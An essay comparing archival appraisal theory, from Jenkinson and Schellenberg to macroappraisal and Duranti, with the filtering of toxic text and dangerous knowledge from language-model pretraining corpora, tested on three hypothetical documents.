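# Archival appraisal theory and the exclusion of harmful text from language-model training data

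## What archival appraisal and training-data filtering are, and how far they compare

Archival appraisal means judging whether records are worth keeping, and for how long. Training-data filtering means leaving certain text out of the data used to train a language model. Archivists have argued about appraisal for more than a century, while developers began filtering text for language models on a large scale only in the late 2010s. Both groups handle more material than their staff could read, and both must decide what to do with hateful or dangerous documents. Since 2020 a few scholars have proposed that filtering is a form of appraisal. If they are right, people who build training data could learn from many mistakes that archivists have already made.

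### Archives, records and the choice of what to keep

A record is a document that someone makes or receives in the course of an activity and keeps as evidence of it, such as a payroll or a ministry's letters. *Selecting and Appraising Archives and Manuscripts* (Yun and Weber, 2026), a manual for working archivists, distinguishes the purpose a record is created for from the purpose it may serve afterward. Most records stop being useful once the activity is finished, for example when a payment has gone through or an order has gone out. A few stay useful as proof of someone's rights, or as sources for family and national history. An archive is an institution that keeps those few, and the word also refers to its collection. Some archives hold only the records of a parent body, such as a government or a company, and others collect the papers of outsiders.

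Archival appraisal is the process of deciding which records to keep permanently. According to the dictionary of the Society of American Archivists, an archivist may appraise a whole collection or a single item, and may weigh the records' authenticity, their completeness and the cost of preserving them. Archivists also consider provenance, which covers who created the records, in what activity and context, and who has held them since. Appraisal leads to disposition, which is either the final destruction of the records or their transfer to an archive. An archive can still restrict access to the records it takes in, redact passages or add notes, but those are separate decisions. The National Archives, which looks after the permanent records of the United States government, gives the examples of a receipt for pencils, which is destroyed, and an executive order, which is kept permanently. The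 agency that creates a class of records proposes how long to keep it, and an approved rule called a retention schedule then sets the period for the whole class, so nobody has to decide on each pencil receipt separately. Only 1 to 3 percent of federal records are kept permanently.

That figure would have shocked archivists centuries ago, who, according to Millar (2017) in *Acquiring archives*, did not even consider keeping only part of what came to them. Typewriters, carbon paper and big government ended that practice. In a talk given in December 1953, Wayne Grover, then Archivist of the United States, estimated that the federal government had created more than seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in its previous 155 years. Grover's *The National Archives at Age 20* reports that agencies created and filed some 4 million cubic feet of records in fiscal year 1953 alone, four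 times the capacity of the National Archives Building. His staff got rid of nearly 3 million cubic feet of older material that year, but the total still grew by about a building's worth. Keeping a tenth of the new records on microfilm would have cost $6 million a year, and the most the agency had ever obtained for microfilming in a year was $55,000.

Much of this paper was not worth keeping. In 1949 Leahy, in *Modern Records Management*, put the share of duplicated or transitory records as high as 95 percent in public agencies, and concluded that only planned destruction of the bulk could save the valuable remainder. Schellenberg (1956), whose bulletin for the National Archives became a standard text on appraisal, added that scholars cannot find their way through so many records. That argument has held up better than the argument from cost. Now that storage is cheap, some archivists want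 to keep everything, but Millar objects that nobody could then tell the core evidence from the worthless records.

Schellenberg also distinguished the primary value that records have for the office that made them from the secondary value they have for everyone else. He divided secondary value into evidence of how the office worked and information about the people and events it dealt with. He warned that no technique would make judging these values "a mechanical operation."

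### How developers build a pretraining corpus

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text from which a language model first learns. During pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts the model so that it better predicts the next fragment of text. Later training, called post-training, shapes how the model answers questions and which ones it refuses.

Most of the text comes from the web, and developers usually prepare it in five steps, though the order varies and they often repeat a step. First, a program crawls the web, following links and saving the pages it reaches. Many developers skip this step and start from Common Crawl, a public store of pages collected by a non-profit organization. Second, software extracts the running text and discards menus and page code. Third, developers remove duplicates, partly because a model is more likely to repeat a passage word for word if the passage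 occurs many times in its training data. Fourth, they filter what is left. Finally, they mix the web text with other material, such as books, scientific papers and computer code, in chosen proportions.

A filter is a rule or program that selects text to exclude. The crudest kind is a block list of words or web addresses whose presence causes text to be removed or sent for review. C4, a widely copied corpus drawn from Common Crawl, excludes every page that contained any word on a list of "bad words." This rule removes a page that quotes a listed word in a court report as well as one that uses it as an insult. Archivists face a similar problem with digital files. Millar describes searching a collection for files with "draft" in the title in order to delete them, and warns that some may be final versions that nobody renamed.

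A classifier, by contrast, is itself a model that gives each text a score, say between 0 and 1, for a property such as toxicity. A person then chooses a threshold above which texts are removed. With a threshold of 0.8, a page that scores 0.85 is removed and a page that scores 0.75 stays. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would remove both, probably along with more novels and news stories that quote abuse. Raising it to 0.9 would keep both, along with more real abuse. Unless the classifier is perfect, no threshold avoids both errors, so whoever sets it is deciding which error to accept.

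Developers have made these choices in very different ways. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) compares four prominent corpora, and the table below draws on that comparison.

| Corpus | Makers | Size and language | Treatment of toxic text | What the makers disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | OpenAI | 0.04 terabytes, English | Block list for sexually explicit and otherwise offensive content | A list of the most frequent web domains; never released the corpus |
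| The Pile | EleutherAI, which began as a grassroots group | 0.8 terabytes, English | Mostly documented it and left it in; deliberately passed over some sources | Some detail on each component, and code for rebuilding some of them |
| ROOTS | BigScience, a workshop of over 1,000 researchers | 1.6 terabytes, 59 languages | Removed documents with a high ratio of flagged words, by language | Many of the decisions, and a tool for searching the corpus |
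| Dolma | Allen Institute for AI | 5.4 terabytes, English | Separate classifiers and rules for each source | Many of the decisions, and code for repeating the work |

Developers also filter for poor writing, private information and overlap with the tests they will later use. Two other categories, toxic text and dangerous knowledge, raise the question of harm most directly. Toxic text is abusive, hateful or demeaning language, as judged by some stated measure, and developers worry that it might give the model a tendency to produce abuse of its own. Dangerous knowledge consists of technical facts that could help someone cause serious harm. Many of these facts also have legitimate uses; a method for growing a virus could help a vaccine laboratory or someone who wants to infect people. Here developers worry that the model will learn a fact correctly, perhaps from a page that looks respectable,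 and pass it on to someone who would misuse it. A word list can pick out pages about pathogens, but the same words appear in ordinary textbooks, so a second, finer judgment is needed to decide which pages to exclude.

### Who made the comparison

Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, addressed machine learning in general, images as well as text. They placed data collection on a scale from "laissez-faire" collecting, which takes whatever is available on the web, to the "interventionist" collecting of a curated archive, which starts from a written mission statement. They drew a working example with four levels from interviews with archivists at the Hoover Archives in Stanford. At the first two levels, committees write the mission statement and turn it into a policy on what to collect and where to look. Professional curators then appraise particular sources, and processors go through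 the accepted material by folder or document and may discard more of it.

Jo and Gebru drew lessons from this and similar practice under five headings: consent, inclusivity, power, transparency, and ethics and privacy. Among other things, they recommend that dataset makers publish a mission statement, record additions and removals, and let communities describe their own material and decide who may use it. They also recommend that institutions share the costs through consortia, and that collecting become a full-time profession with a code of ethics, so that collectors have something to lose if they lower their standards under pressure from an employer.

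Jo and Gebru's test case was WebText, which OpenAI assembled by following links from the discussion site Reddit. A page qualified if the post that linked to it had at least three more votes for it than against. OpenAI also applied its block list and removed Wikipedia articles to avoid overlap with its later tests. Jo and Gebru nonetheless classed WebText as laissez-faire. Reddit's American users were more likely to be young, male and urban, and votes are a doubtful measure of quality. Their main remedy was to add text, for example by recording oral histories in rural communities. For exclusion, they proposed only that committees including outside experts rule on sensitive or extremist material.

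A committee could not do this page by page. WebText held about 8 million documents. Someone who read one a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 67 years to read them all, and Dolma is 135 times the size. Jo and Gebru conceded that the larger scale of machine-learning data and the commercial motives behind much of it were difficulties. They also granted that selective collecting concentrates power in the collectors, but answered that several layers of reviewers still spread power more widely than leaving the decisions to a single engineer.

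Also in 2020, Schoenebeck and Conway explicitly proposed archival appraisal theory in *Data and Power* as a framework for deciding what data to preserve. Desai, Pasquetto, Jacobs and Card later drew on both 2020 papers and applied the idea to language models. They argued that pretraining corpora are informal archives and that the people who filter them are doing appraisal.

Desai and colleagues reasoned that archives and corpora both gather cultural material and determine what others can later make of it. Inclusion helps a text survive and lends it some authority, so whoever selects the text holds power. Every filter depends on a view of what counts as good or harmful language, and for whom, even though engineers present filters as technical. For example, a "quality" filter that favors text resembling Wikipedia has tended to select against writing from poorer and more rural areas. They asked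 developers to document what they exclude and why, to build search tools like the guides archivists write for their readers, and to involve affected communities in setting the criteria.

Desai and colleagues' claim that filters involve value judgments is hard to dispute, since someone must choose a measure of toxicity and a threshold. Their claim that corpora function as archives is weaker. It holds only so far as people rely on corpora, or on the models trained on them, to learn about history and culture, and Desai and colleagues stated it conditionally. They also acknowledged that most corpora carry little or no information about provenance. Their worked examples were toxic language, privacy and test contamination, so applying the comparison to dangerous knowledge extends it.

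### Where the comparison is weak

Filtering at this scale is mechanical, but Schellenberg's warning about mechanical operations doesn't rule out the comparison, because archival disposal is partly mechanical too. No federal archivist read 4 million cubic feet of paper. A clerk who destroys pencil receipts under a retention schedule uses no more judgment than is needed to apply a block list, because the judgment was made when the schedule was written. The schedule and the filter differ in how they define a class. The schedule defines it by the activity that produces the records, such as buying supplies, which the agency knows before the first receipt exists. A toxicity classifier uses only the words on the page. The schedule also has a known proposer and approver, whereas Desai and colleagues found that most corpus makers give little account of how or why they chose. An archivist who objects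 to automatic filtering should therefore object more to how the rule was made than to its application by a machine.

Appraisal is harder for originals because they cannot be replaced. The National Archives, for example, holds the only signed Declaration of Independence. Millar observes that whatever an archive does not keep is normally gone forever, and uses an imaginary fish-packing plant to show how scarcity changes a record's worth. The archivist can destroy twenty boxes of the plant's sales receipts if its annual reports survive, but will probably keep a single receipt if nothing else does. A training corpus holds copies, so a page that a filter removes is still on the web, and usually still in Common Crawl. Permanent loss, the gravest reason for caution in appraisal, is therefore mostly not a concern in filtering. Some risk remains because web pages change and disappear, and Desai and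 colleagues point out that a corpus could end up with the only surviving copy of one. They add that such a copy, stripped of images and layout, is a poor substitute for a proper web archive.

Copying also makes exclusion less effective. Shredding a unique document destroys whatever it alone contained, but deleting one web page does little to remove a fact that a hundred other pages repeat. A curator who wants to keep a dangerous method out of a model therefore has to look for it throughout the corpus. If the curator deletes a page by mistake, they can restore it in the next version of the corpus, but a model already trained without it won't change until someone trains it further. Filtering, like archival appraisal, can also produce what historians call the "silences of the archives," meaning the people and events that a collection leaves out. If a filter discards a community's writing, that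 community is missing from the model's training even if all its pages are still online.

The difference between a reader and a model seems to me the most serious of all for harmful text.

A historian who opens a folder of racist letters can see who wrote them and treat them as evidence of racism. Pretraining has no such step, and it rewards the model for predicting an abusive sentence just as it does for predicting one that condemns the abuse. Jo and Gebru cite a case involving sources that a historian of prejudice would want an archive to keep. Researchers derived numerical representations of words from historical Google Books and a corpus of older American English, and the representations reproduced stereotypes about Asians.

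Archivists' practice of preserving ugly evidence therefore cannot settle what belongs in a training corpus, but it still has some relevance. Sources can influence human readers too, and Desai and colleagues describe archivists who worry about how hateful language in colonial records has influenced the histories written from them. Those archivists consult experts and members of the affected groups, then mark or annotate the offensive passages. Training on abusive text also does not guarantee abusive output. A model may need examples of abuse to recognize it, and post-training can change how it responds. Experiments can measure the effect of such text on a model, while archivists usually cannot measure the effect of a letter on its readers.

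Archival appraisal and training-data filtering differ more when the material contains dangerous knowledge. More than 95 percent of the records in the National Archives are declassified and open to all researchers, and the institution can preserve the rest while restricting who reads them. A developer has no equally clean way to restrict access to a single fact in a trained model. The developer can limit who uses the model or train it to refuse certain questions, but the fact stays in every copy of the model.

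The two fields also differ in purpose. Schellenberg defined a record's secondary value as its value to people other than the office that made it. To judge that value, an archivist has to guess what questions people will ask in the future. Corpus makers select text mainly to improve a model's performance on chosen tasks, often for a company that keeps the data to itself. They can therefore test a decision in a way archivists cannot, by training one model with the disputed text and another without it and comparing the two. But the comparison covers only what they thought to measure, and a test written in standard English will not detect the loss of a dialect.

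The contrast is also not a sharp one, because company archives serve their companies and corpora are often used for purposes beyond their makers' own. OpenAI never released WebText, but others rebuilt it as OpenWebText, which became part of The Pile and was used to train many more models. Developers who had no part in choosing WebText's rule of thumb about Reddit votes therefore ended up relying on it. Academic researchers assembled BookCorpus for a model that judged the similarity of sentences. Google researchers then used it to train BERT, an influential early language model, and several later models were trained on it too. Critics later found problematic content and likely copyright violations in BookCorpus. Its creators no longer distribute it, but versions are still available from other sources.

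## Deciding whose judgment and whose purposes count

The developers who reused WebText accepted a selection that Reddit's voters had already made. Readers in an archive similarly depend on someone's decision, made long ago, about what to keep. Archivists have disagreed since the 1920s about who should make that decision. John Ridener's history of archival theory, *From Polders to Postmodernism* (Litwin Books), treats the dispute as one about how much power an individual archivist should have over an archive's contents. The dispute is also about purpose, because an archivist who selects for historians will keep different papers from one who selects for the courts.

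Suppose a curator is building a pretraining corpus and must decide whether to include three documents, invented here to show where the theories disagree. The first is a forum thread in which several people racially abuse another user and a few others answer back. The second is an essay by a victim of such abuse, who quotes it word for word. The third is a technical paper about a disease-causing organism, with results that would help a medical laboratory but could also help someone make a weapon. A block list of racial slurs would remove the thread and the essay but keep the paper.

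### Leaving the choice to whoever made the record

The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson published *A Manual of Archive Administration* in 1922, when archivists were dealing with the paper left over from the First World War. Duranti (1994) quotes its central passages in *The Concept of Appraisal and Archival Theory*. For Jenkinson, an archive consists of documents that people drew up or used in the course of business and then kept for their own reference. A clerk who entered a payment in a ledger, for example, was not writing for historians. Jenkinson concluded that such documents are impartial toward later readers' questions, and even that they "cannot tell . . . anything but the truth."

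Duranti explains that he meant only that the documents are impartial, since the people who made them had interests like anyone else. For example, a ministry's letters may be full of lies, but they are still good evidence of which lies its officials told.

An archivist who destroys a document because it seems useless therefore brings into the collection the personal judgment that Jenkinson most wanted to keep out. Since somebody still had to discard papers, he gave that job to the administrators who had made them, on the condition that they consider only the needs of their own practical business and not think of themselves as producers of historical evidence.

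Officials often fail to meet that condition, because they know how their files might look. Even when archivists have the final say, they may depend on what officials tell them. In 1945 and 1946 the US National Archives approved FBI requests to destroy files, relying on the bureau's own descriptions of their contents. Its archivists reviewed those decisions only in 1978, under public pressure, and a year later historians, journalists and campaigners sued to stop the destruction.

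A follower of Jenkinson can answer that archivists have biases too. Files selected only by officials at least reflect one set of biases, which a historian of that office wants to study. If archivists also select, the historian has to separate their biases from the officials'. England built its public records system in the 1950s on the further assumption that the records an office continues to need are roughly the ones scholars will want. That is plausible for land titles but much less so for surveillance files.

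A corpus builder who followed Jenkinson would take whatever writers and site owners had left online and would not remove any of it for its content. Writers could withdraw their own text, and forum moderators could delete abuse that was driving members away, since running the forum is their practical business. Creators on the web can already take a page down, put it behind a login, or post a robots.txt file asking crawlers to stay out.

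### Asking what later readers will need

Schellenberg gave priority to the reader, whereas Jenkinson had given it to the office that created the records. He also made secondary value, a record's value to users other than that office, part of what defines an archive. In *Informational Values* (Schellenberg, 1956), a chapter of his bulletin, he observed that archives value most of their modern public records for what they reveal about people, events and conditions, and a smaller part for what they reveal about the government. He told archivists to check whether the information was available elsewhere, how concentrated and legible it was, and how much it mattered.

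Jenkinson replied in 1957 that a conjuror may use a hat to produce a rabbit, but this is no reason to put rabbits into the definition of a hat. He allowed that research value might affect how archivists treat a record. This limits his objection, since an archivist with a full building has to decide how to treat records. A more damaging weakness of Schellenberg's theory is that archivists must guess what future researchers will ask. Schellenberg partly conceded this, writing that his standards could never be precise and that nobody should regard them as final. But *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (Schellenberg, 1956) also argues that an accountable government should preserve some minimum of evidence about how it was organized and how it worked, whether or not anyone can foresee a use for it.

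As a filter, his test would keep text that gives later users something they could not learn as well from the rest of the corpus. There would be a strong reason to keep a page in a rarely written dialect, and almost none to keep the ten-thousandth copy of a stock insult.

Mark Greene, an American archivist, wanted to count actual readers instead of guessing about future ones. *The Surest Proof* (1998) starts from the Minnesota Method, a scheme for choosing among business records, and checks its criteria against three studies of how often scholars and the public used business archives. If almost nobody opens a class of record, that is a reason to stop collecting it or to discard what the archive already has. The institution's mission determines whose use matters, since a company archive exists for the company's staff and a state historical society for the public.

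However, use depends on earlier selection. Nobody can request a file that an archivist shredded in 1950, and people whose families appear nowhere in the catalogue have little reason to visit. Some evidence also goes unread for decades until a court needs it. The old glossary of the Society of American Archivists quotes a defender of the approach who admits it is imperfect but asks whether the alternatives are any better. That is an effective reply to Schellenberg's guesswork, but not to his demand for a minimum of evidence regardless of use. Greene granted that the argument ultimately depends on what one thinks archives are.

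Developers already work much as Greene recommended when they compare models trained with and without some body of text. A filter based on these comparisons would exclude kinds of text that don't measurably help the model's intended users. It would also have the same flaw as Greene's approach. If a model handles a language badly, speakers of that language will use the model less, and their low usage will then look like a lack of need.

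### Judging by the values of the time

Hans Booms, later president of the German Federal Archives, started from an East German archivist's claim that only a socialist society could solve the problem of archival value. In *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage*, Booms (1972) examined the rules that East Germany had adopted in 1965 and found that Marxist ideology had shaped their vocabulary but hardly affected the method. Like some of their western colleagues, the East Germans ranked records by the function and seniority of the office that had made them.

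He agreed with his opponents, however, that archivists absorb their values from the society around them and cannot step outside it. He therefore proposed judging records by what mattered to people when the records were new. A team of archivists would study the published opinion of a short period, at most twenty years, and list the events and disputes that people then thought important. They would publish the list as a "documentation plan" and keep the records that best documented the items on it.

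Nobody in western Europe tried the plan. In his 1991 talk *Uberlieferungsbildung*, Booms reported that the first response from a colleague came on the day he retired in 1989 and was a complete rejection. The colleague, who had directed appraisal at the Federal Archives for ten years, argued that human values are too complex to harmonize for a whole society and that the public would never have approved such a plan.

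Booms then learned that his East German critics had written a documentation plan of their own, which they finished in 1984 and classified. Having no free press to study, they filled it with party resolutions and press releases. The plan called for records proving that socialism had triumphed in the late 1980s, when the state was in fact falling apart. They told him that they had never used it to appraise files.

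In reply, Booms gave up on public approval. He also dropped the advisory board he had once wanted, because the historians he had worked with tended to rate the records useful for their own research as the most important. He kept a working chronicle of what people had argued about, which archivists would use together with a study of which office had done what. He still insisted that archivists judge records by the values of the time, except for the records of a communist regime. For those, he thought archivists should apply the standards of a pluralist democracy, since they could not put themselves inside such a different system.

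That exception damages his theory, because if archivists may set aside the values of the time whenever they find them alien enough, they are judging by their own values. The same difficulty arises with racist writing. Booms's test concerns importance, not approval, so a curator who followed it would keep abuse that formed part of a public quarrel and drop stray insults that nobody noticed. But where the targets of abuse could not publish, the published opinion of the time came largely from other people, including their abusers. A curator would learn little from it about what mattered to the targets.

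### Planning the collection before gathering it

In *The Archival Edge*, his presidential address to American archivists in October 1974, Ham complained that the profession took whatever turned up. He cited the historian Howard Zinn, who had told the same society in 1970 that its records favored government, business and the military and left the poor in obscurity. Ham added that in a midwestern state famous for its beer, none of the archives' finding aids mentioned brewing, so a researcher a thousand years from now might conclude that brewing was unknown in Milwaukee. He also warned that an archivist who follows the fashions of historians is "nothing more than a weathervane."

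Historians complain of gaps like this, known as archival silences, which are hard to interpret. A researcher who finds no records from brewers cannot tell whether the brewers wrote nothing, threw their papers away, or offered them to an archivist who refused them. Ham proposed that archivists first decide what a record of society should cover and then collect it, recording interviews and taking photographs if necessary. His institution in Wisconsin had approached civil rights, student and anti-war groups in the 1960s, before many of them dissolved, and he thought those collections would probably not exist otherwise. The new acquisitions that archivists reported in the 1940s included almost nothing on labor, protest or social welfare, but by 1974 such records made up nearly a quarter of the total. Ham attributed the rise partly to archivists' hard work and partly to changes in society, so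 it shows only that the balance of collections can shift within a generation.

In *Who Controls the Past*, Samuels (1986) proposed "documentation strategies" to guide this kind of selection. Archivists, record creators and record users agree on which documents are needed for an issue, activity or region, then look for them across many institutions.

In *The Archivist as Collector*, Cappon answered Ham in 1976 with two objections that still have force. First, a record that an archivist makes to fill a gap is made for posterity, so it lacks the chief virtue of what Cappon called the "innocent document," which nobody wrote with history in mind. Second, an archivist who collects only what seems representative may deprive scholars of the odd cases they need to judge what was representative. Cappon pointed to the plantation records that a collector had assembled at Chapel Hill, which successive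 generations of historians used to study slavery from widely varying points of view. A plan drawn up at the start could hardly have listed all those uses.

After reviewing twenty years of writing on the subject, Abraham (1991) suggested in *Collection Policy or Documentation Strategy* that the difference between the new strategy and an ordinary collection policy "may be more apparent than real." In *Improving Our Disposition*, a talk given the same year, Samuels described her study of what colleges and universities do, which she intended as a guide to choosing their records. Planners can check their own tastes against a list of an institution's activities, which partly answers Abraham. The list does not address Cappon's point about posterity, though Ham could fairly say that an honest interview distorts the past less than having no record.

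Before filtering a corpus, the curator writes down which people, subjects and varieties of language it should represent. The curator then checks what each filter removes against that list and looks for missing text. Cappon's suspicion would apply if the curator filled a gap by paying people to write or by having a model generate the text.

Terry Cook, at the National Archives of Canada, shifted the focus of appraisal planning from subjects to functions. In *Building an Archives*, Cook (1996) discussed architecture, where archivists disagree about which buildings and architects to document and even about what architecture is for. He thought that predicting research value helped little there. In macroappraisal, which the Canadian archives had adopted in 1991, archivists ask what an institution does and how citizens deal with it before they turn to its records.

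Booms had already objected in 1972 that the activities of government offices do not make up all of political life. Cook urged archivists to look for marginalized people in the records of their dealings with institutions, where they appear as applicants, prisoners or complainants. This helps, but those records usually describe them in an official's words. A filter based on Cook's model would rate each source by the activity that produced it, such as court reporting or peer review, before considering its vocabulary.

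### Refusing to assign value

Duranti rejected any attempt to assign value to records. She argued that the documents in an archive get their meaning from their relations with one another, so each has a place no other could fill and all are equally necessary to the whole. An archivist who ranks them is judging content, even if the archivist claims to rank only offices or functions, because the reason for preferring one office is a belief that it produces better content. Discarding the low-ranked documents changes the meaning of the rest to suit an outsider's opinion.

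Duranti did allow selection by the office that creates the records. When clerks replace drafts with a final version, or detailed sheets with a summary, they reduce the volume of records and concentrate their meaning, because they are following the logic of the work.

That leaves far too much paper. Duranti described reducing it as a problem of method to solve later, and said only that archivists should carefully define their jurisdictions and acquisition policies. But whoever defines a jurisdiction can leave people out of it. She also held archivists accountable for what they fail to acquire, and it is hard to call a gap a failure without saying that the missing papers had value.

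A defender could reply that a boundary fixed in advance, for reasons unrelated to what any document says, is harder to skew than document-by-document judgment. This is right, and it is the part of her theory that a corpus builder can use most. The builder would announce a scope, such as every paper in certain open repositories, and then remove only duplicates and superseded drafts.

### The three documents under seven rules

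| Theory behind the rule | Who decides | Abusive thread | Victim's essay | Technical paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkinson: the maker's own needs | Writers, forum moderators, journals | Keep, unless moderators deleted it in running the forum | Keep, unless its author withdraws it | Keep, unless its author or journal withdraws it |
| Schellenberg: what later users could learn | Curator | Keep some examples; thousands more add little | Keep, as testimony nobody else could give | Keep, unless other text covers the same facts better |
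| Greene: demonstrated use | Curator, guided by tests and usage figures | Drop, unless it improves something users do | At risk if few users ask about such experiences | Keep, since medical users want it |
| Booms: importance at the time | Curator, guided by published opinion | Keep if it belongs to a public dispute | Keep on the same condition | Keep if the research mattered to people then |
| Ham and Samuels: a plan | Curators, writers and users together | Keep as many as the plan calls for | Keep, and look for more | Keep if the plan covers the field |
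| Cook: the activity behind the text | Curator, judging institutions | Drop if the forum had little public role | Keep if it describes dealings with police, schools or employers | Keep, as a product of public research |
| Duranti: no judgment of value | Whoever set the scope | Keep if in scope | Keep if in scope | Keep if in scope |

The paper does well under every rule, which is a problem for anyone looking to appraisal theory for a case for removing dangerous knowledge. These theorists treated informativeness as a reason to keep a document, and none of the rules counts against a document the harm a reader might do with it. Greene's rule would even count a weapon-maker's interest in the paper in its favor, because usage figures do not distinguish between readers. An archive can manage this problem by keeping the paper and restricting access to it. A developer who wants to exclude the paper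 from a corpus needs a separate argument about harm, and has to weigh it against the value that appraisal theory describes well.

Curators who look for what only one person could have written are the most likely to keep the essay, and those who count demand are the least likely. No rule in the table excludes it for quoting a slur, which is the only thing a block list would detect. If a company says it wants to represent the experience of minorities and also runs a block list over its corpus, an auditor can easily test that claim by asking how many essays like this one the list removed.

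Opinions differ most about the thread, and the disagreement is about purpose. A team building tools for forum moderators needs plenty of real abuse, along with replies objecting to it, while a team building a reading tutor for children does not. Greene's rule lets each team decide for its own users. But if other developers reuse the corpus, as they did WebText and BookCorpus, Schellenberg's concern for later users becomes relevant again.

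### What the crawler has already chosen

The South African archivist Verne Harris argued in *The Archival Sliver* (2002) against the defense that Jenkinson and Duranti seem to offer developers, that those who don't filter can't be accused of imposing their judgment. An archive that kept every record in a country would still hold only a sliver of what had happened there, because most of life leaves no record. Officials then destroy part of that sliver, and archivists take a fraction of what is left. Harris had good reason to think that power shapes each of these steps, because the apartheid state's security services had destroyed large quantities of their own files before the 1994 elections.

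Even if power shapes every archive, some selections can still be better than others. An archivist who knows that the police burned their files can look for the prisoners' letters and tell readers what is missing. On Harris's view, the curator should disclose who made each cut, including the cuts that came before the filter, but the view gives no rule about which of the three documents to remove.

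For *Legibility Machines*, Summers (2020) interviewed people who build web archives and spent a year observing a large, federally funded archive. Summers found that people and software together make selection decisions repeatedly and mostly out of sight, rather than at one moment. Pages also vanish before anyone can choose them. Summers cites an estimate that about a quarter of all links break every seven years.

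Several selections are made before anyone discusses toxicity. A crawler cannot fetch everything, so somebody has to decide where it starts and what it fetches first. Common Crawl gives priority to sites that rank highly by the links pointing to them, which favours large forums over personal blogs. Around two-fifths of its pages are in English, though fewer than one in five people speak the language, and WebText, The Pile and Dolma were then designed as English corpora.

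To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose people post 1,000 abusive threads on large forums and 1,000 essays by victims on small blogs. The crawler follows links and collects 900 of the threads and 100 of the essays, so the "unfiltered" corpus contains nine threads for every essay. A block list that removes nine-tenths of both leaves 90 threads and 10 essays, and the ratio stays at nine to one. A better filter that removes nine-tenths of the threads but none of the essays would leave 90 threads and 100 essays, which is much closer to the equal numbers people wrote.

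Not filtering is therefore not neutral. There is some truth in the weaker claim that a developer who leaves the crawl alone adds no further judgment about content, and that nobody designed link-ranking to favor abuse over testimony. That may matter when people assign blame, but the model learns from nine threads for every essay regardless of intent. Duranti's tolerance for selection by routine does not extend to this case either, because she meant the routines of the office that wrote the documents, and link-ranking had no part in writing the essay.

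None of this justifies any particular filter. If the crawl has already left out most of a group's writing, an imprecise filter can remove much of the rest.

### What survives of Jenkinson's warning

Jenkinson's trust in raw documents does not carry over to the web. His argument depended on clerks who had no audience in mind, whereas most people who publish a page want someone to read it, and many write to rank well in search engines. Duranti describes a precedent in Roman law, which treated documents in a public archive as trustworthy. Private persons began depositing false documents there so that they would be trusted, and legislators had to start checking the form of documents as well. Similarly, anyone who knows that a crawler favors well-linked sites can arrange for links to their own pages, so a curator who removes those pages is not corrupting impartial evidence.

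The warning does hold when someone uses a corpus as evidence of what people wrote. The number of racist posts in a filtered corpus depends as much on the filter as on what people posted, so a researcher may report that abuse declined in a year when the developer only lowered the threshold for removal. The developer can avoid this error by keeping the unfiltered corpus for study and training on the filtered one.

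Jenkinson was also right to worry about the selector's motives. He let administrators destroy records only if they weren't thinking about their reputation, and a company that filters its own training data has a reputation to protect. It may remove text because a model trained on it would harm people, or because a journalist might find the text in the corpus. The two motives can produce the same block list, but they lead to different decisions about something like the victim's essay, which looks terrible in a keyword search but may do a model no harm.

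Perhaps his most practical claim is that a document's significance depends on its connections to others inside and outside its group. If a filter deletes the abusive posts from the thread but leaves the replies, a model is trained on angry responses without the posts that provoked them. If the filter deletes the whole thread, the objections are lost along with the abuse. The choice to judge a post, a thread or an entire forum can therefore matter as much as the standard of judgment.

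## Choosing whether to judge sources, documents or passages

Archivists have mostly stopped reading every letter, although it is the most careful way to appraise an archive. They judge a whole series at once, such as all of a pension office's application files, and many first ask what the office is for. People who build corpora have lately moved in the opposite direction, from deleting entire pages, as C4's block list did, to deleting single words in the newest experiments.

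### Why archivists stopped reading every item

The volume of records forced the change, but judging files one at a time also led to bad decisions. *From the Top Down* (Bailey, 1997) describes how, before 1991, departments asked the National Archives of Canada to rule on whatever was filling their storerooms, usually case files on individual clients. Archivists often judged those files without the related policy papers. Almost any file is evidence of some act and contains information useful to somebody, so an archivist who looks for value in one will usually find it. The archives accumulated a backlog of records of little value.

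Macroappraisal, the method Terry Cook developed there, reverses the order. Staff sorted 156 federal institutions into four priority groups and then ranked the divisions inside each institution. They used a division's laws, mandate and structure to predict where the best evidence of its work should be, and opened files only afterwards, to test the prediction.

Bailey applied this to the branch that paid pensions and family allowances, which held 45 kilometres of records, including nearly 50 million client files. Under an earlier ruling, the archives had taken in a sample of the medical files of disability pension claimants, which came to 382.5 metres over ten years. A 1990 appraisal of the Pension Appeals Board showed that the board's files were a better source. Each opened with a full copy of the original application and everything added at lower levels of appeal, and 85 to 90 percent of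 the board's cases concerned disability. Bailey therefore recommended keeping no routine client files below the highest level of appeal.

That saved a lot of shelf space, and Bailey thought the appeal files documented routine dealings as well as disputes. But claimants who accepted a refusal do not appear in them, and those claimants are unlikely to be a random sample.

Bailey also had to change the original hypothesis in each of four appraisals after examining the records. The pension branch's electronic data looked worth keeping until the policy files showed that the branch already produced detailed statistics from it. At the Medical Research Council, grant files seemed suitable for sampling, but a few small groups, such as awards to distinguished scientists, covered whole careers and were worth keeping in full. The Dutch national archives had meanwhile adopted a scheme called PIVOT, which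 selects government acts and keeps all the records of those acts, with no provision for an archivist to examine them. Bailey sided with PIVOT's critics. The Society of American Archivists likewise treats macroappraisal as the first of two stages, followed by an appraisal of the records themselves.

Functions are also hard to turn into transfer instructions. For example, Bailey at first asked one department to transfer all files on how a welfare program had developed its payment process. The department's records staff objected that a clerk would have to read every file to find out whether it qualified. Bailey went back to listing file numbers, and in one case had to specify a labelled drawer in a filing cabinet. Despite these difficulties, Library and Archives Canada still uses the method and still puts the context in which records were created ahead of their content, as its *A brief history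 of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records* confirms.

### Sites, documents and tokens

In a corpus, a web address is the closest equivalent to Bailey's file numbers, because a program can act on it without reading the page. A curator who excludes a whole site is judging a source. This saves a lot of work but carries a large risk of removing valuable text along with the harmful, since one forum may host both a racist thread and a support group for the people it targets.

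Biological data is easier to divide into clear classes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded every virus that infects eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. This rule is simple to state and check, and nobody had to predict what each genome would teach the model. However, it also excludes viruses that infect only plants, and it gives less protection than it appears to, because other researchers later improved some of the model's risky abilities by training it further on the missing genomes.

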